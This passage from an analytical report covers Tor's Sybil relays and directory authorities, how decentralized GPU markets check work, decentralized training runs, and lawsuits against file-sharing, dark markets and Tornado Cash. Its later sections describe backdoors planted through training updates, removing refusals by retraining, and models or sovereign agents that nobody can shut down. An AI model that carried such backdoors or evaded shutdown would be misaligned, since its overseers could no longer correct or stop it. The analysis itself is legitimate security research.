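Philipp Winter and colleagues searched nine years of Tor's archives for groups like KAX17. *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016) describes their program, which compares the hourly lists and looks for relays that come and go together or change their identity keys unusually often. Given one bad relay, the program also finds the relays with the most similar settings.

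A scanner fetched web pages through every exit relay and checked whether anything had changed on the way. Between August 2014 and January 2016 it found 251 malicious exits, and Tor then blocked all of them.

The study describes twenty groups in detail. Thieves ran some and academic researchers ran others, while still others were probably infected home computers whose owners didn't know they were running a relay. The purpose of several groups remained unclear, so the Tor Project had to choose between exposing users to a possible attack and losing useful bandwidth.

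The largest group appeared in December 2014, when someone started 4,615 relays in Google's cloud. They would have made up almost half of the directories that help users find hidden services, which are websites reachable only through Tor. But the authorities began rejecting them after ten hours, before they had been online long enough to qualify as directories.

*Sybil Attack on 2025-11-20* (nusenu, 2025) reports another large wave on 20 November 2025, of about 900 new relays that used the naming schemes of well-known operators. One volunteer, who runs five relays called forest1 to forest5, found six copies of forest3, each with contact details stolen from somebody else. None of the new relays was an exit.

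By the evening of 21 November, the relays had disappeared from Tor's public status page. Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, explained that enough authorities had rejected them to keep them off the list (Roger, 2025). The relays were still running, although the volunteer had assumed that their owner had switched them off.

| Group | Relays | How they arrived | Time before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
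| Google cloud relays, 2014 | 4,615 | All at once | 10 hours |
| Relays with copied names, 2025 | About 900 | All at once | About a day |
| Relays from a suspected research project, 2013–14 | About 120 | In batches | About nine months for the earliest |
| First group that tampered with Bitcoin sites, 2014–15 | Two at first, then about two dozen | Gradually | About eight months |
| KAX17 | Roughly 600 in the last large removal | In repeated waves | At least four years, with an earlier removal in 2019 |

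Tor responds quickly to crude attacks but slowly to patient ones. Winter and colleagues found the relays that tampered with Bitcoin sites only because the scanner caught the tampering. The relays had too little in common to be found by comparing settings or uptimes. Two similar groups followed, each appearing as Tor blocked the previous one. When the team tested its similarity search on known groups of malicious exits, no search found every member, so the study's count of hidden groups is a minimum.

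A false identity costs more on Tor than on most networks because each relay needs its own bandwidth to attract traffic. The authorities also limit how many relays can share one internet address. But Douceur's result implies that these measures cannot stop an attacker with enough money.

After the 2025 attack, nusenu urged operators to adopt a verifiable name. A relay's description gives a web domain, and the operator lists their genuine relays there, so an impostor who copies the description fails the check. By 14 November 2026, 38% of relays passed, according to 1AEO's *Tor Network Health Dashboard*, while another 49% gave a domain but failed the check. Because so many relays fail, the authorities can't treat a failed check as proof of bad intent. One person can also use two domains, as in the MCP registry.

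### The relays that promised money

The Tor Project has also removed relays for a reason other than hidden ownership. In November 2023, it announced the removal of relays connected to a cryptocurrency scheme run by outsiders, who promised tokens to people who set up relays. Cimpanu (2023) put the number removed at about 1,000 in *Tor Project removes 1k relays linked to cryptocurrency scheme*.

*Safeguarding the Tor network* (isabela, 2023) gives the Tor Project's reasons for removing some relays. Some of them did not meet the project's requirements. Staff had spoken to operators who didn't understand which project they were contributing to, or who ran relays in places where doing so could endanger them. Payment might also attract people with bad intentions and harm the volunteer spirit that sustains the network. The team proposed removing the relays, and the authorities voted in favor.

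The danger to operators is a good reason to act. The appeal to volunteer spirit is a weaker safety argument, because it concerns why people run relays rather than what the relays do. A paid operator can pass on traffic honestly, and KAX17's operator ran hundreds of relays without any visible payment. But the Tor Project had a practical reason to be wary of rewards. Researchers had studied them for years without finding a safe scheme, partly because payments can be faked and can reveal who was using the network. isabela remained open to a better proposal, and the Tor Project published a procedure for submitting one.

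### What people do through Tor

In all these cases, Tor removes relays for how they behave. By design, it has no comparable way to police its users. The authorities do not carry users' traffic, and no honest relay knows both who is making a request and where it is going. Tor therefore cannot enforce rule (c), that nobody helps with a forbidden task. Police who want to shut down a criminal hidden service have to find its operators in other ways.

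Relay operators can still refuse some kinds of traffic. Each exit has an exit policy, a list of the internet addresses and ports it will connect to. A port is a number that usually indicates the type of service, such as 443 for encrypted web pages or 25 for mail between servers. Tor's standard policy blocks port 25, so spammers cannot easily use the network to flood mail servers.

The hourly list includes a summary of each exit's policy, and clients choose an exit that accepts the port they need. Most operators choose not to run an exit. On 14 November 2026, 2,861 of 10,176 relays were exits. Of these, 82% restricted the ports they served, and 86% accepted ordinary web traffic (1AEO).

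An exit policy protects the operator from complaints, but it doesn't usually stop the user, whose client switches to another exit. A port becomes unusable only if every exit refuses it. Blocking a port is also imprecise, because a newspaper and a fraudulent shop both use port 443. An operator can block a particular site's address but can't allow lawful requests to it while refusing unlawful ones.

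### Less to steal

Tor reduced one kind of abuse by making it less profitable. In May 2020, a single party controlled roughly 23% of Tor's exits, according to Security Affairs' *KAX17 threat actor is attempting to deanonymize Tor users*. Such a party could make money by altering unencrypted web pages, for instance to divert Bitcoin payments.

Most websites now support HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between the browser and the site and lets the browser detect changes. But many people first reached a site through an unencrypted link, and a bad exit could interfere before the site switched them to HTTPS. In 2022, Tor Browser 11.5 made HTTPS-Only mode the default, so the browser now asks for an encrypted connection from the start and warns the user if it can't get one. gk predicted this would be a "game-changer" because it would remove much of the reason to run a bad exit.

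The older evidence supports that prediction. Of the 251 malicious exits that Winter and colleagues listed, 238 either tampered with the switch to HTTPS or replaced addresses in unencrypted pages. HTTPS-Only mode would have blocked or at least exposed nearly all of these attacks. As of 14 November 2026, only 42 relays had the BadExit mark, but this count excludes relays that the authorities had removed entirely and malicious relays that nobody had caught.

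HTTPS enforces rule (a), unaltered data, much as BitTorrent's hashes do, so users depend less on the exit relay being honest. An exit can still drop a connection or see which site someone is visiting, and encryption doesn't stop a party like KAX17 from matching the timing of traffic.

### How central the authorities are

Nine servers determine which relays the network may use, so critics have reason to call Tor centralized. Users and relay operators did not elect the people who run these servers. The Tor Project's *Introducing Bastet, Our New Directory Authority* (2017) describes them as "we-know-you-and-have-had-many-beers-with-you" volunteers.

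After the November 2021 removal, one relay operator complained that the Tor Project was increasingly managing the network, and warned that European law might treat it as an online platform. Koppen replied that volunteers ran the relays and that a majority of authorities, not the Tor Project's staff, had rejected these ones. That is formally right, but the authorities rely on the Network Health team's recommendations, and they approved the removals in 2021 and 2023. Because the nine authorities act on the same advice, their judgments are not independent, and the vote protects better against one corrupt or coerced authority than against a mistake by the team.

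Another critic objected to removing relays just because nobody knew their operators. gk answered that Tor did not do this and did not want to see anyone's government ID. Still, missing contact details had counted against the relays rejected in September 2021, so an anonymous operator starts under some suspicion.

The authorities' votes are public, so anyone can see which authorities rejected or marked a relay. The methods for finding bad relays are partly secret, because attackers would learn to avoid them if they were public. The Tor Project calls this one of the few areas where it has to balance secrecy against openness. Gmail is just as secretive about its spam filters, and its decisions are much harder for outsiders to see.

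Control of the list gives the authorities considerable power, even though they cannot read users' traffic or switch off anyone's machine. In 2026 the Tor Project announced it would drop some old fields from the directory data, which would stop version 0.4.8 of its software from working (*Sunsetting Tor 0.4.8*). By mid-November, every relay that 1AEO counted ran version 0.4.9 or later.

Because the authorities are few and well known, they are also easy targets. In October 2024, an attacker faked traffic from them and other relays so that their hosting companies would receive abuse complaints (gus, 2024, *Defending the Tor network*). The Tor Project and its helpers traced and stopped the attack on 7 November. Users were not affected.

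For about eleven days in July 2026, only seven authorities' votes went into the list, according to 1AEO's *The HSDir Population Was Still About 37% Below Its June Plateau*. The network kept working, but any three of the seven could then have kept a relay off the list.

Tor could avoid some of this by letting each user choose whom to trust, as Bluesky's users choose their labelling services, but a client with an unusual list of relays would also use unusual paths, and an observer could recognise its user by them. Tor's users are harder to tell apart when they all have the same list, which requires somebody to decide which relays are on it.

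## How decentralized compute markets check work

Tor's scanner catches a relay that alters a web page by comparing the result with what the page should look like. A customer who pays a stranger to run a computation usually doesn't know the right answer in advance. For example, an archive might rent a stranger's GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, to summarize 10,000 old letters with a large open-weight language model. The stranger could run a model a tenth of the size, charge for the large one and keep the difference. The smaller model's summaries would probably still look plausible.

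Decentralized compute markets have several ways to catch a host that falsely claims to have run the agreed program, but these checks can't show that the program was harmless.

### How the markets work and how big they are

On networks such as Akash and io.net, anyone can supply or rent GPUs. A protocol matches suppliers with renters, and they need no contract with each other (Hu and Rong, 2026, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*).

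On Akash, a customer posts an order on a blockchain, stating the hardware it needs and the most it will pay. Hosts bid, the customer picks one, and the host draws its pay from the customer's deposit while the job runs. On Golem, hosts publish offers and the customer's software negotiates with them directly. The company io.net groups suppliers' GPUs into clusters and rents them out.

Bittensor works like a set of contests. Each of its "subnets" has a task, participants called miners do the work, and others called validators score it. The blockchain then pays both groups in new tokens.

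Reliable figures for the size of these markets are scarce, partly because suppliers can profit from claiming to have machines that don't exist. In April 2024, as io.net prepared to hand out tokens, people tried to claim a share by connecting fake GPUs, about 1.8 million of them in one spike, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

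io.net had recently reported more than half a million machines on its network. It ran tests and cut that to 120,000 "verified" machines, but cheaters had beaten the tests too. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports a final count of about 12,000, though even this figure comes from the company's chief executive.

Figures for 2026 mostly measure money. Yuma, an investment company, has deposited $200 million in Bittensor, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*, which relies on Yuma's own announcement. The size of the deposit doesn't measure how much computing anyone does on Bittensor.

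Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a language model on Bittensor. An average of 24.4 participants were active at a time, and each was supposed to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, or about 195 in total. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, surveyed the field in August and concluded that mainstream AI developers had not yet really adopted decentralized infrastructure.

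### Running the job twice

The simplest check is to give the same job to two strangers and compare the results. BOINC, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, has long done this for scientific projects that run on volunteers' home computers. The project accepts the results if they match and otherwise sends the job to another volunteer. Some volunteers have faked results, even though they earn only credit on a public ranking.

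Running every job twice doubles the compute required. BOINC can reduce this by duplicating fewer jobs for volunteers with good records, but a cheater can build up a good record first.

The method also works only if honest machines get the same answer. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, and a long calculation can magnify the differences, so BOINC can send both copies of a job to machines of the same type. With a language model, both machines also have to use the same sequence of random numbers to pick words.

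Collusion is a bigger problem. If one cheat controls a fraction f of the machines and the customer picks two hosts at random, the cheat receives both copies of the job with probability f² and can return matching false results. If the results differ, the customer can redo the job itself or ask a third random host to break the tie. The cheat may control the third host too, so using one raises the share of false results that the customer accepts from f² to 3f² − 2f³.

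| Machines the cheat controls | False results accepted if the customer settles ties | False results accepted if a third stranger settles ties |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 9% | 21.6% |

False identities raise f. If io.net had accepted all 1.8 million fake GPUs as real and assigned jobs to devices at random, the fakes would have received both copies of nearly every job.

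### Spot checks backed by a stake

Checking only a few jobs and punishing cheats heavily takes much less computation than checking every job. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a version of this for AI training. Contributors deposit a stake, the network occasionally recomputes a piece of their work, and anyone whose result is wrong by more than a small tolerance loses the stake.

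Suppose that cheating on a job gains the host g, that the customer checks the job with probability q, and that a caught cheat loses the stake S and gets no pay. Cheating then gains (1 − q)g on average and costs qS. Honesty pays when

> qS > (1 − q)g, or equivalently S > g(1 − q)/q.

If a provider gains 1 euro per job by cheating and the customer checks 1% of jobs, the stake must be more than 99 euros to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the customer checks 10%, just over 9 euros is enough. Rechecking 1% of jobs adds only about 1% to the computing cost.

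A stake of 99 euros is enough only if the host runs one job at a time. A host with 500 jobs in progress could cheat on all of them before the first check came back. It would gain 495 euros on average from the unchecked jobs and would almost certainly lose its stake, so the stake would have to be about 498 euros to deter cheating. Long points out that contributors therefore have to tie up money as well as supply hardware.

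False identities can help a cheater if strangers also do the checking. If the cheater controls 30% of the checkers, only 0.7% of jobs get an honest check, and the stake for a single job rises to about 142 euros.

Checkers also need a reason to keep checking. If the stakes deter everyone from cheating, a checker who looks carefully finds nothing and earns no more than one who doesn't look. Some designs therefore include deliberate errors and a jackpot for whoever finds them.

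Bittensor pays validators more when their scores for miners agree with those of other validators, weighted by stake. The scores were public, so some validators copied them and collected the reward without checking anything. In 2024 Bittensor's developers introduced a method that keeps scores secret for a while, so that validators can copy only old ones. This works only if the miners' performance changes in the meantime, because otherwise the old scores are still nearly right.

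### Narrowing a dispute to one step

When a checker accuses a host of cheating, someone has to decide who is right. A blockchain can act as the referee, but running a whole AI job on one would be far too expensive. The two sides can first narrow their disagreement to a single step:

1. Each side records hashes of the state of its computation as it goes along.
2. They compare the hashes from the halfway point. If these match, the disagreement arose in the second half. If not, it arose in the first.
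3. They divide that half in two and repeat until one step is left.
4. The referee runs that step and penalizes whoever got it wrong.

A computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. The method adds little work when nobody disputes the result, but at least one honest party has to check the work and get its challenge to the referee in time. Some networks built on top of Ethereum use this method and make people wait about a week to withdraw money, which would be too slow for an agent that needs an answer in seconds.

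The referee's software can also have bugs. Optimism, one of these networks, opened its dispute system to everyone in June 2024. Two months later, after audits found flaws, its operators temporarily went back to a version that only approved parties could use.

GPU rounding is a problem here too, because two honest machines can get different results for the same step. Gensyn, a company that applies this method to AI, wrote its own versions of common GPU operations so that results would be identical across machines.

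### Fingerprints of a model's activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that tolerates small rounding differences. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. The check uses the largest activations as a fingerprint.

Every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer and packs them, with their positions, into 258 bytes. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model, which is much faster than generating the text because the GPU can process all the tokens at once. The checker then compares its activations with the host's, and rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 values are badly off or if the remaining differences are too large.

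An ordinary hash, like BitTorrent's, would no longer match after even the smallest rounding difference. The largest activations are much more stable. In the tests, honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches. There were at least 67 when the host secretly told the model to praise tacos, and at least 125 when the host used a different model.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that the check can be up to 100 times as fast as writing the text. At that speed, a customer can check every answer with about as much computing as it would take to recompute 1% of them. In the stake formula, q is then 1 and the required stake is zero, so the customer only needs to refuse to pay for bad work.

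Mathematical proofs can show that a computation was done correctly without rerunning the model, but they still take far too long to produce. Ong and colleagues calculate that zkLLM, a system that generates such proofs, would need about 23 days for a 2,000-token answer.

TOPLOC's checker needs the model's parameters, so outsiders can use the method only on open-weight models. Ong and colleagues also describe ways to fool it. A host can generate the text with a small model, then run the large model over it once to get the right fingerprints. TOPLOC also has trouble detecting some lower-precision number formats and slight retraining. Missing slight retraining matters for safety because it can take very little to remove a model's refusals. Customers may be able to cheat too, by searching for prompts that magnify rounding errors until an honest host fails the check.

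### Attestation and physical attacks

Another method uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas in some processors. When the archive's job starts in one, the processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that originates in the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation. The archive checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and confirms that the hash matches that of the program it ordered. It then sends the letters, encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.

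Attestation takes little time, nobody has to repeat any work, and the host can't read the customer's data. But the customer has to trust the manufacturer and assume nobody has tampered with the hardware. Intel and AMD do not promise full protection against someone with physical access to a server. Guards and locked doors make up for this in a company's data centre, but in an open market the customer needs protection from the host, who may have the machine at home.

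In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues connected less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted the key used to sign Intel's attestations. An earlier estimate had put the cost of equipment for this kind of physical attack at around $170,000. With the key, they could sign attestations for programs that ran with no protection. They also ran AI jobs outside the sealed area while passing Nvidia's equivalent check for GPUs.

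One compromised machine can endanger a whole network. The same team attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data confidential. All its validators share one master key, so the researchers only had to break into one machine to get it.

The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory, and a software update can't fix it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for better hardware unrealistic and proposes checking who manages the machine. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors, and the customer compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. It shows that the machine belongs to the organisation, which still has to keep intruders away from it.

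Chuang and colleagues report that several networks are adopting similar checks. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a large cloud company. These measures make attestation more reliable by making the market less open, since the customer trusts a company it knows instead of a stranger.

### Two training runs with strangers

INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B are language models that their developers trained with the help of people they had not vetted.

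In 2025, Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, made INTELLECT-2 by further training QwQ-32B, an open-weight model. Strangers' machines generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and the company's own cluster used those answers to update the model. The strangers' machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the cluster.

Trusted validators checked random samples of the answers, usually within a minute. Producing the TOPLOC fingerprints slowed the strangers' machines by only about 1%. Jaghouar and colleagues added checks for other ways to cheat:

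- A host might cut answers short to save time, so each answer had to reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model was reasonably likely to stop.
- A host might let a smaller model write the text. The validators looked for too many words that the large model considered unlikely.
- A host might pick easy problems, so a formula based on its address and the training step chose the problems for it.
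- A host might report impossible scores, so the validators rejected any outside a set range.

The last check tests whether a score is within the allowed range, so it doesn't catch a host that reports a pass for a wrong answer. To catch that, somebody has to mark the answer again. If a submission failed the checks, the host lost its stake and its place in the network.

Covenant-72B went further by having strangers train the model. Each participant trained its own copy for 30 steps on assigned data and uploaded a compressed list of changes. A validator chose up to 20 of these updates, and every participant applied the average of those chosen.

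The validator judged each update by how much it improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with that on other data. An update that helped more with the other data got a negative score, since the participant had probably copied it or skipped the assigned work. The system also scaled the updates so that no single one could dominate.

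On average, 16.9 of the 24.4 active participants contributed to each update. The resulting model was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against Llama's 65.6%, but did worse on some other tests. Bad contributions therefore didn't ruin the model, although we can't tell from this how many people tried to sabotage it.

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants. They call this a minimum because a Bittensor identifier can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several identifiers, so there may have been fewer independent participants.

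The validator's score also measures only how useful an update is. A participant could submit an update that improves the model's predictions but also trains it to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. The sample would reveal this only if it included the phrase. According to Long, even training methods with a mathematical guarantee against malicious participants have proved vulnerable in practice.

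### The right program can still do harm

Suppose a fraudster rents the same GPU as the archive and uses the same model to write 10,000 phishing emails. Two hosts produce identical emails, the fingerprints match and the attestation is valid. The checks work as intended and protect the fraudster from being cheated by the host.

Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for trusted computing in general. Trusted computing can prove that a certain program produced an output from a certain input. It can also prove that the program fetched a weather report from a certain website, but not that the report is true. These methods extend rule (a), that data arrives unaltered, from messages to computations, but by themselves they do nothing to enforce rule (c), that no agent helps with a forbidden task.

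*Attestable Audit* suggests a way for a developer to have private software certified without showing it to anyone. An auditing program running in sealed hardware examines the software and certifies that it has a certain property. The auditing program could certify that a harness contains a spending cap, for example, but not that the software will never help a criminal, because nobody can write a reliable test for that.

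The remaining option is to refuse the customer. A company that sells through its own website, as io.net does, can forbid harmful uses in its terms and close accounts. But an Akash customer can post an order directly to the blockchain, where nobody approves accounts. Each Akash host can still decline to bid or end a job it has accepted. Like a Tor exit policy, this protects the host, but the customer can move to another host.

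By default, Golem also restricts a customer's program to contacting websites on a list the host accepts, so a stranger can't easily use the host's machine to scan a website for security holes. A program can still do plenty of harm without an internet connection.

A host can act on a customer's purpose only if it can find it out. Sealed hardware makes this harder by hiding the program's data from the host. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that run in such hardware and pay their own costs, so even the people who launched them can't shut them down.

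The best-documented exclusions from these markets involve suppliers rather than customers. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves had stopped token payments to Covenant's subnets and taken away the company's control over its community channels. Three people jointly hold the keys for upgrading the network, and Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled them. Steeves responded without addressing the allegations.

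If Dare is right, one person could cut off a major project on a network advertised as having no one in charge. That power could stop a dangerous project, but here it was apparently used to settle a business dispute. Tor's authorities can also exclude participants, but they need a majority and their votes are public.

### Could anyone switch off a shared model?

Long worries that a collectively trained model might be impossible to stop, and calls this the "No-Off Problem". A few people at a company can order its servers shut down if its model becomes dangerous, but a model run by thousands of strangers keeps working as long as enough of them stay online. Participants who earn money from the model have a reason to stay, and others have a reason to join. A persuasive model might also recruit new participants itself.

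This concern applies most clearly to a model that nobody holds in full. In Long's proposal, each participant holds only a part, and no group can assemble the rest for less than the cost of training a new model. *Agora* (2026) demonstrates part of the technology by training a language model across consumer GPUs, with different machines handling different layers. But splitting a model doesn't by itself prevent copying, because someone who controls one machine for each set of layers can collect all the parts.

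A partial walkout might fail to stop a model. Suppose a model is split into 20 parts, each held by ten machines, and it stops if all ten holders of any part leave at once. If each holder independently leaves with a probability of 50%, the chance of stopping the model is only about 2%. At 90%, the model almost certainly stops. But if holders leave gradually, newcomers can copy the parts before they disappear, and anyone who has saved a part can bring it back later.

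As an emergency measure, Long suggests ruining a dangerous training run by repeatedly joining it and submitting bad updates. If each update has a 1% chance of being checked and the stake is 99 euros, 10,000 bad updates would cost about 9,900 euros in lost stakes, which a government could easily pay. But this sabotage can't affect a finished model, and it becomes less effective as the network gets better at checking work. If checks are cheap and nearly perfect, Long thinks the only option left might be to disrupt the physical communication network.

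Long, who works at Pluralis Research, which develops this kind of training, nevertheless argues that it would reduce the overall risk from AI because no single company would control the model, the training data would be public, and nobody could take a copy and remove its safeguards. Long also claims that this openness would eliminate the risk of hidden, deliberately planted behaviour, but a participant can plant such behaviour through its updates even if everyone can inspect the original data.

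Long also argues that paid networks could assemble far more computing power than any company. Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for the 350,000 GPUs that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. But Bitcoin miners use specialized chips that can't train language models, so the comparison only shows how much hardware people will buy for a reward. By contrast, Covenant-72B attracted about 195 GPUs at a time.

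The training runs so far have also depended on parts that someone could switch off. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged all their updates through storage run by the American internet company Cloudflare. INTELLECT-2 needed Prime Intellect's training cluster and a central server that assigned the work. Hu and Rong cite both as examples of training becoming "fully decentralized", which overstates how decentralized either run was. Both developers published the finished models for anyone to download, so nobody can recall them now, but the same is true of any open-weight model that a single company trains.

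Some of these central parts may disappear. Jaghouar and colleagues plan to replace Prime Intellect's central server with a peer-to-peer system, so that the network can keep running without it.

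## How courts and governments act on decentralized networks

INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B both depended on a few identifiable companies, and a government that wanted to stop such a project would probably start with them. Unlike a Mastodon administrator or a Tor authority, a government imposes rules on people who may never have agreed to them. It has four kinds of target:

- **Developers** write the software. They may be unable to change it once others run it, but a court can still punish them for how they designed or promoted it.
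- **Operators** run a server, website or relay and can switch it off.
- **Users** carry out the forbidden acts. There may be millions of them, so prosecutors can only make examples of a few.
- **Intermediaries** are companies or services that users depend on and that can refuse to serve them, such as hosting companies, domain registrars, app stores, exchanges and payment firms.

Intermediaries are usually the easiest to pressure, because they have offices and licences to lose and earn little from any one customer. The social network Gab's suppliers, for example, dropped it in 2018 without a court order.

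### Napster, Grokster and The Pirate Bay

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy songs directly from one another's computers. The company's servers held the index of who had which song. Record companies sued, and in 2001 a US appeals court held that Napster had to block songs once it knew they infringed copyright. The company couldn't filter the index well enough to satisfy the trial judge, so it switched the service off that July. This stopped the whole network because users couldn't search for songs without the index.

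Grokster's file-sharing program passed searches between users' computers, so the company couldn't stop a particular exchange of files, and two lower courts ruled in its favour for that reason. In 2005 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. Grokster had tried to attract former Napster users and had not tried to develop a filter. It closed that November and agreed to pay $50 million, but copies of the program already on people's computers could still trade files.

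Swedish police seized The Pirate Bay's servers in May 2006, but the site was back within three days. In 2009 a Stockholm court sentenced four people connected with the site to a year in prison each. Another raid, in December 2014, kept it offline for about seven weeks. The site was easy to revive because it stored little data. From 2012 it mostly listed magnet links, which contain only a torrent's hash. A client uses the hash to get everything else from other peers. One user fitted the links for the whole site into a file of about 90 megabytes. Anyone with such a file could open a copy of the site under a new name, and many people did.

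### What lawsuits and blocks did to copying

From September 2003, the American record industry also sued users, about 35,000 of them over five years. The share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% that spring to 14% at the end of the year, according to surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project. Some of the drop may come from people no longer admitting to downloading. Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided that problem by tracking what more than 2,000 people shared. Heavy sharers cut back the most, but plenty of music remained available.

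The suits worked better than the small risk of being sued would suggest. If 18 million Americans were still downloading, 7,000 suits a year reached about one in 2,600. With a typical settlement of around $4,000, the expected cost per downloader was roughly $1.50 a year. People were probably reacting to the news coverage, and that kind of fear can wear off. In April 2009, a Swedish law made it easier for copyright owners to identify file sharers. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang estimated that the law reduced internet traffic in Sweden by 16% over the next six months, after which the effect largely disappeared.

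Courts in several countries have ordered internet providers to block pirate sites. Brett Danaher and colleagues compared British users who had visited the blocked sites with others who hadn't. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users went to other pirate sites or got round the block, and their use of legal services didn't rise. Blocking 53 sites in 2014 reduced piracy and raised the use of paid legal services by roughly 7% to 12%. The film industry helped fund the research centre where some of Danaher's co-authors worked, but Joost Poort and colleagues also found that blocking The Pirate Bay in the Netherlands had no lasting effect.

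Cheap legal streaming probably did more to reduce music piracy than any of these measures. As Spotify spread across Norway, the number of songs copied illegally there fell from about 1.2 billion in 2008 to 210 million in 2012, according to a survey by the research firm Ipsos. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that Spotify displaced both piracy and paid downloads. Removing a legal source can also increase piracy. When the American network NBC took its programmes off Apple's iTunes store in December 2007, piracy of those programmes rose by about 11% relative to other networks' shows.

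This success can be fragile, as it has been in film and television. MUSO, a company that tracks piracy, counted 130 billion visits to pirate sites in 2020 and 229 billion in 2023, by which time studios had spread their programmes over many competing subscriptions. Legal pressure and legal supply also help each other, because a block pushes people towards paid services only if there is one they want. Governments have this option with few networks, because a lawful service can replace a pirated album but not a stolen password or a hired break-in.

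### Hidden markets on Tor

Silk Road, a market that mainly sold illegal drugs, ran as a hidden service on Tor from 2011. Police closed it by finding the person who ran it. A tax investigator searched the open web for the earliest mention of Silk Road and found a forum post. The user who wrote it had elsewhere given an email address in the name of Ross Ulbricht. The FBI also located the site's server in Iceland. The FBI said the site's login page had leaked the server's IP address, but many security researchers doubted this. In October 2013 agents arrested Ulbricht in a San Francisco library, with the site's controls open on a laptop.

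Silk Road 2.0 opened five weeks later. Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin copied the pages of 16 markets over more than two years and found that total sales recovered within months.

In November 2014 police in several countries seized Silk Road 2.0 and more than two dozen other sites, this time partly using information gathered inside the Tor network. A judge later confirmed that Carnegie Mellon University researchers studying Tor had identified the internet address of a Silk Road 2.0 staff member, and investigators had obtained it by subpoena. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni found that these closures, too, had only a small, brief effect on the trade.

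In 2017, Dutch police tried something more damaging by secretly taking over a market called Hansa and running it for about four weeks. Meanwhile, American and Thai authorities closed AlphaBay, the largest market, and many of its users moved to Hansa, where the police were recording their messages and delivery addresses. Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh found that sellers who moved on from Hansa were more likely to change their names and encryption keys than sellers from AlphaBay. Sellers who did this lost the reviews that made customers trust them, so the police had forced some of them to start again as distrusted newcomers, as in Friedman and Resnick's model.

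The effect of a seizure also depends on the market's size. After German police seized the servers of Hydra, a giant Russian-language market, in April 2022, hidden markets' total revenue fell from $3.1 billion in 2021 to about $1.5 billion in 2022, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis. Tor kept running, and successors soon competed for Hydra's customers.

### How Tornado Cash hides a payment

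Unlike the hidden markets, Tornado Cash had no server and no one who ran it. It is a mixer, a service that hides the link between the sender and the recipient of a payment. It consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, in this case Ethereum, where anyone can read every transaction. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change these programs.

Suppose a donor wants to support a political cause without showing everyone a full payment history. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, describe how this works:

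1. The donor's software picks a secret number and computes a hash from it. The donor sends the hash and exactly 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, to the contract, which adds the hash to a list.
2. The donor waits while other people make deposits of the same size.
3. To withdraw, the software produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the donor knows the secret behind one of the hashes on the list, without revealing which one.
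4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to a new address.

A paid go-between called a relayer usually submits the withdrawal, because the new address has no money for the transaction fee and sending it some from the donor's old address would reveal the connection between the two.

If the pool holds N unclaimed deposits, an observer with no other clues has a 1 in N chance of matching a withdrawal to its deposit. The remaining users therefore become easier to trace whenever someone leaves.

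### The sanctions and the companies that obeyed

Thieves also used the mixer. In March 2022, hackers stole $625 million from a blockchain project called Ronin and sent hundreds of millions through Tornado Cash, according to *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026). On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. This made it illegal for Americans to deal with the contracts.

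The contracts kept working, but the main websites went offline. Wallet programs disabled access to the mixer or showed warnings, and companies that pass users' transactions to the blockchain refused to pass on those involving the mixer. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, by the blockchain data seller Bitquery, counted every Ethereum deposit up to August 2026 and found that three of the largest relayers stopped within days. Seven of the ten largest never returned.

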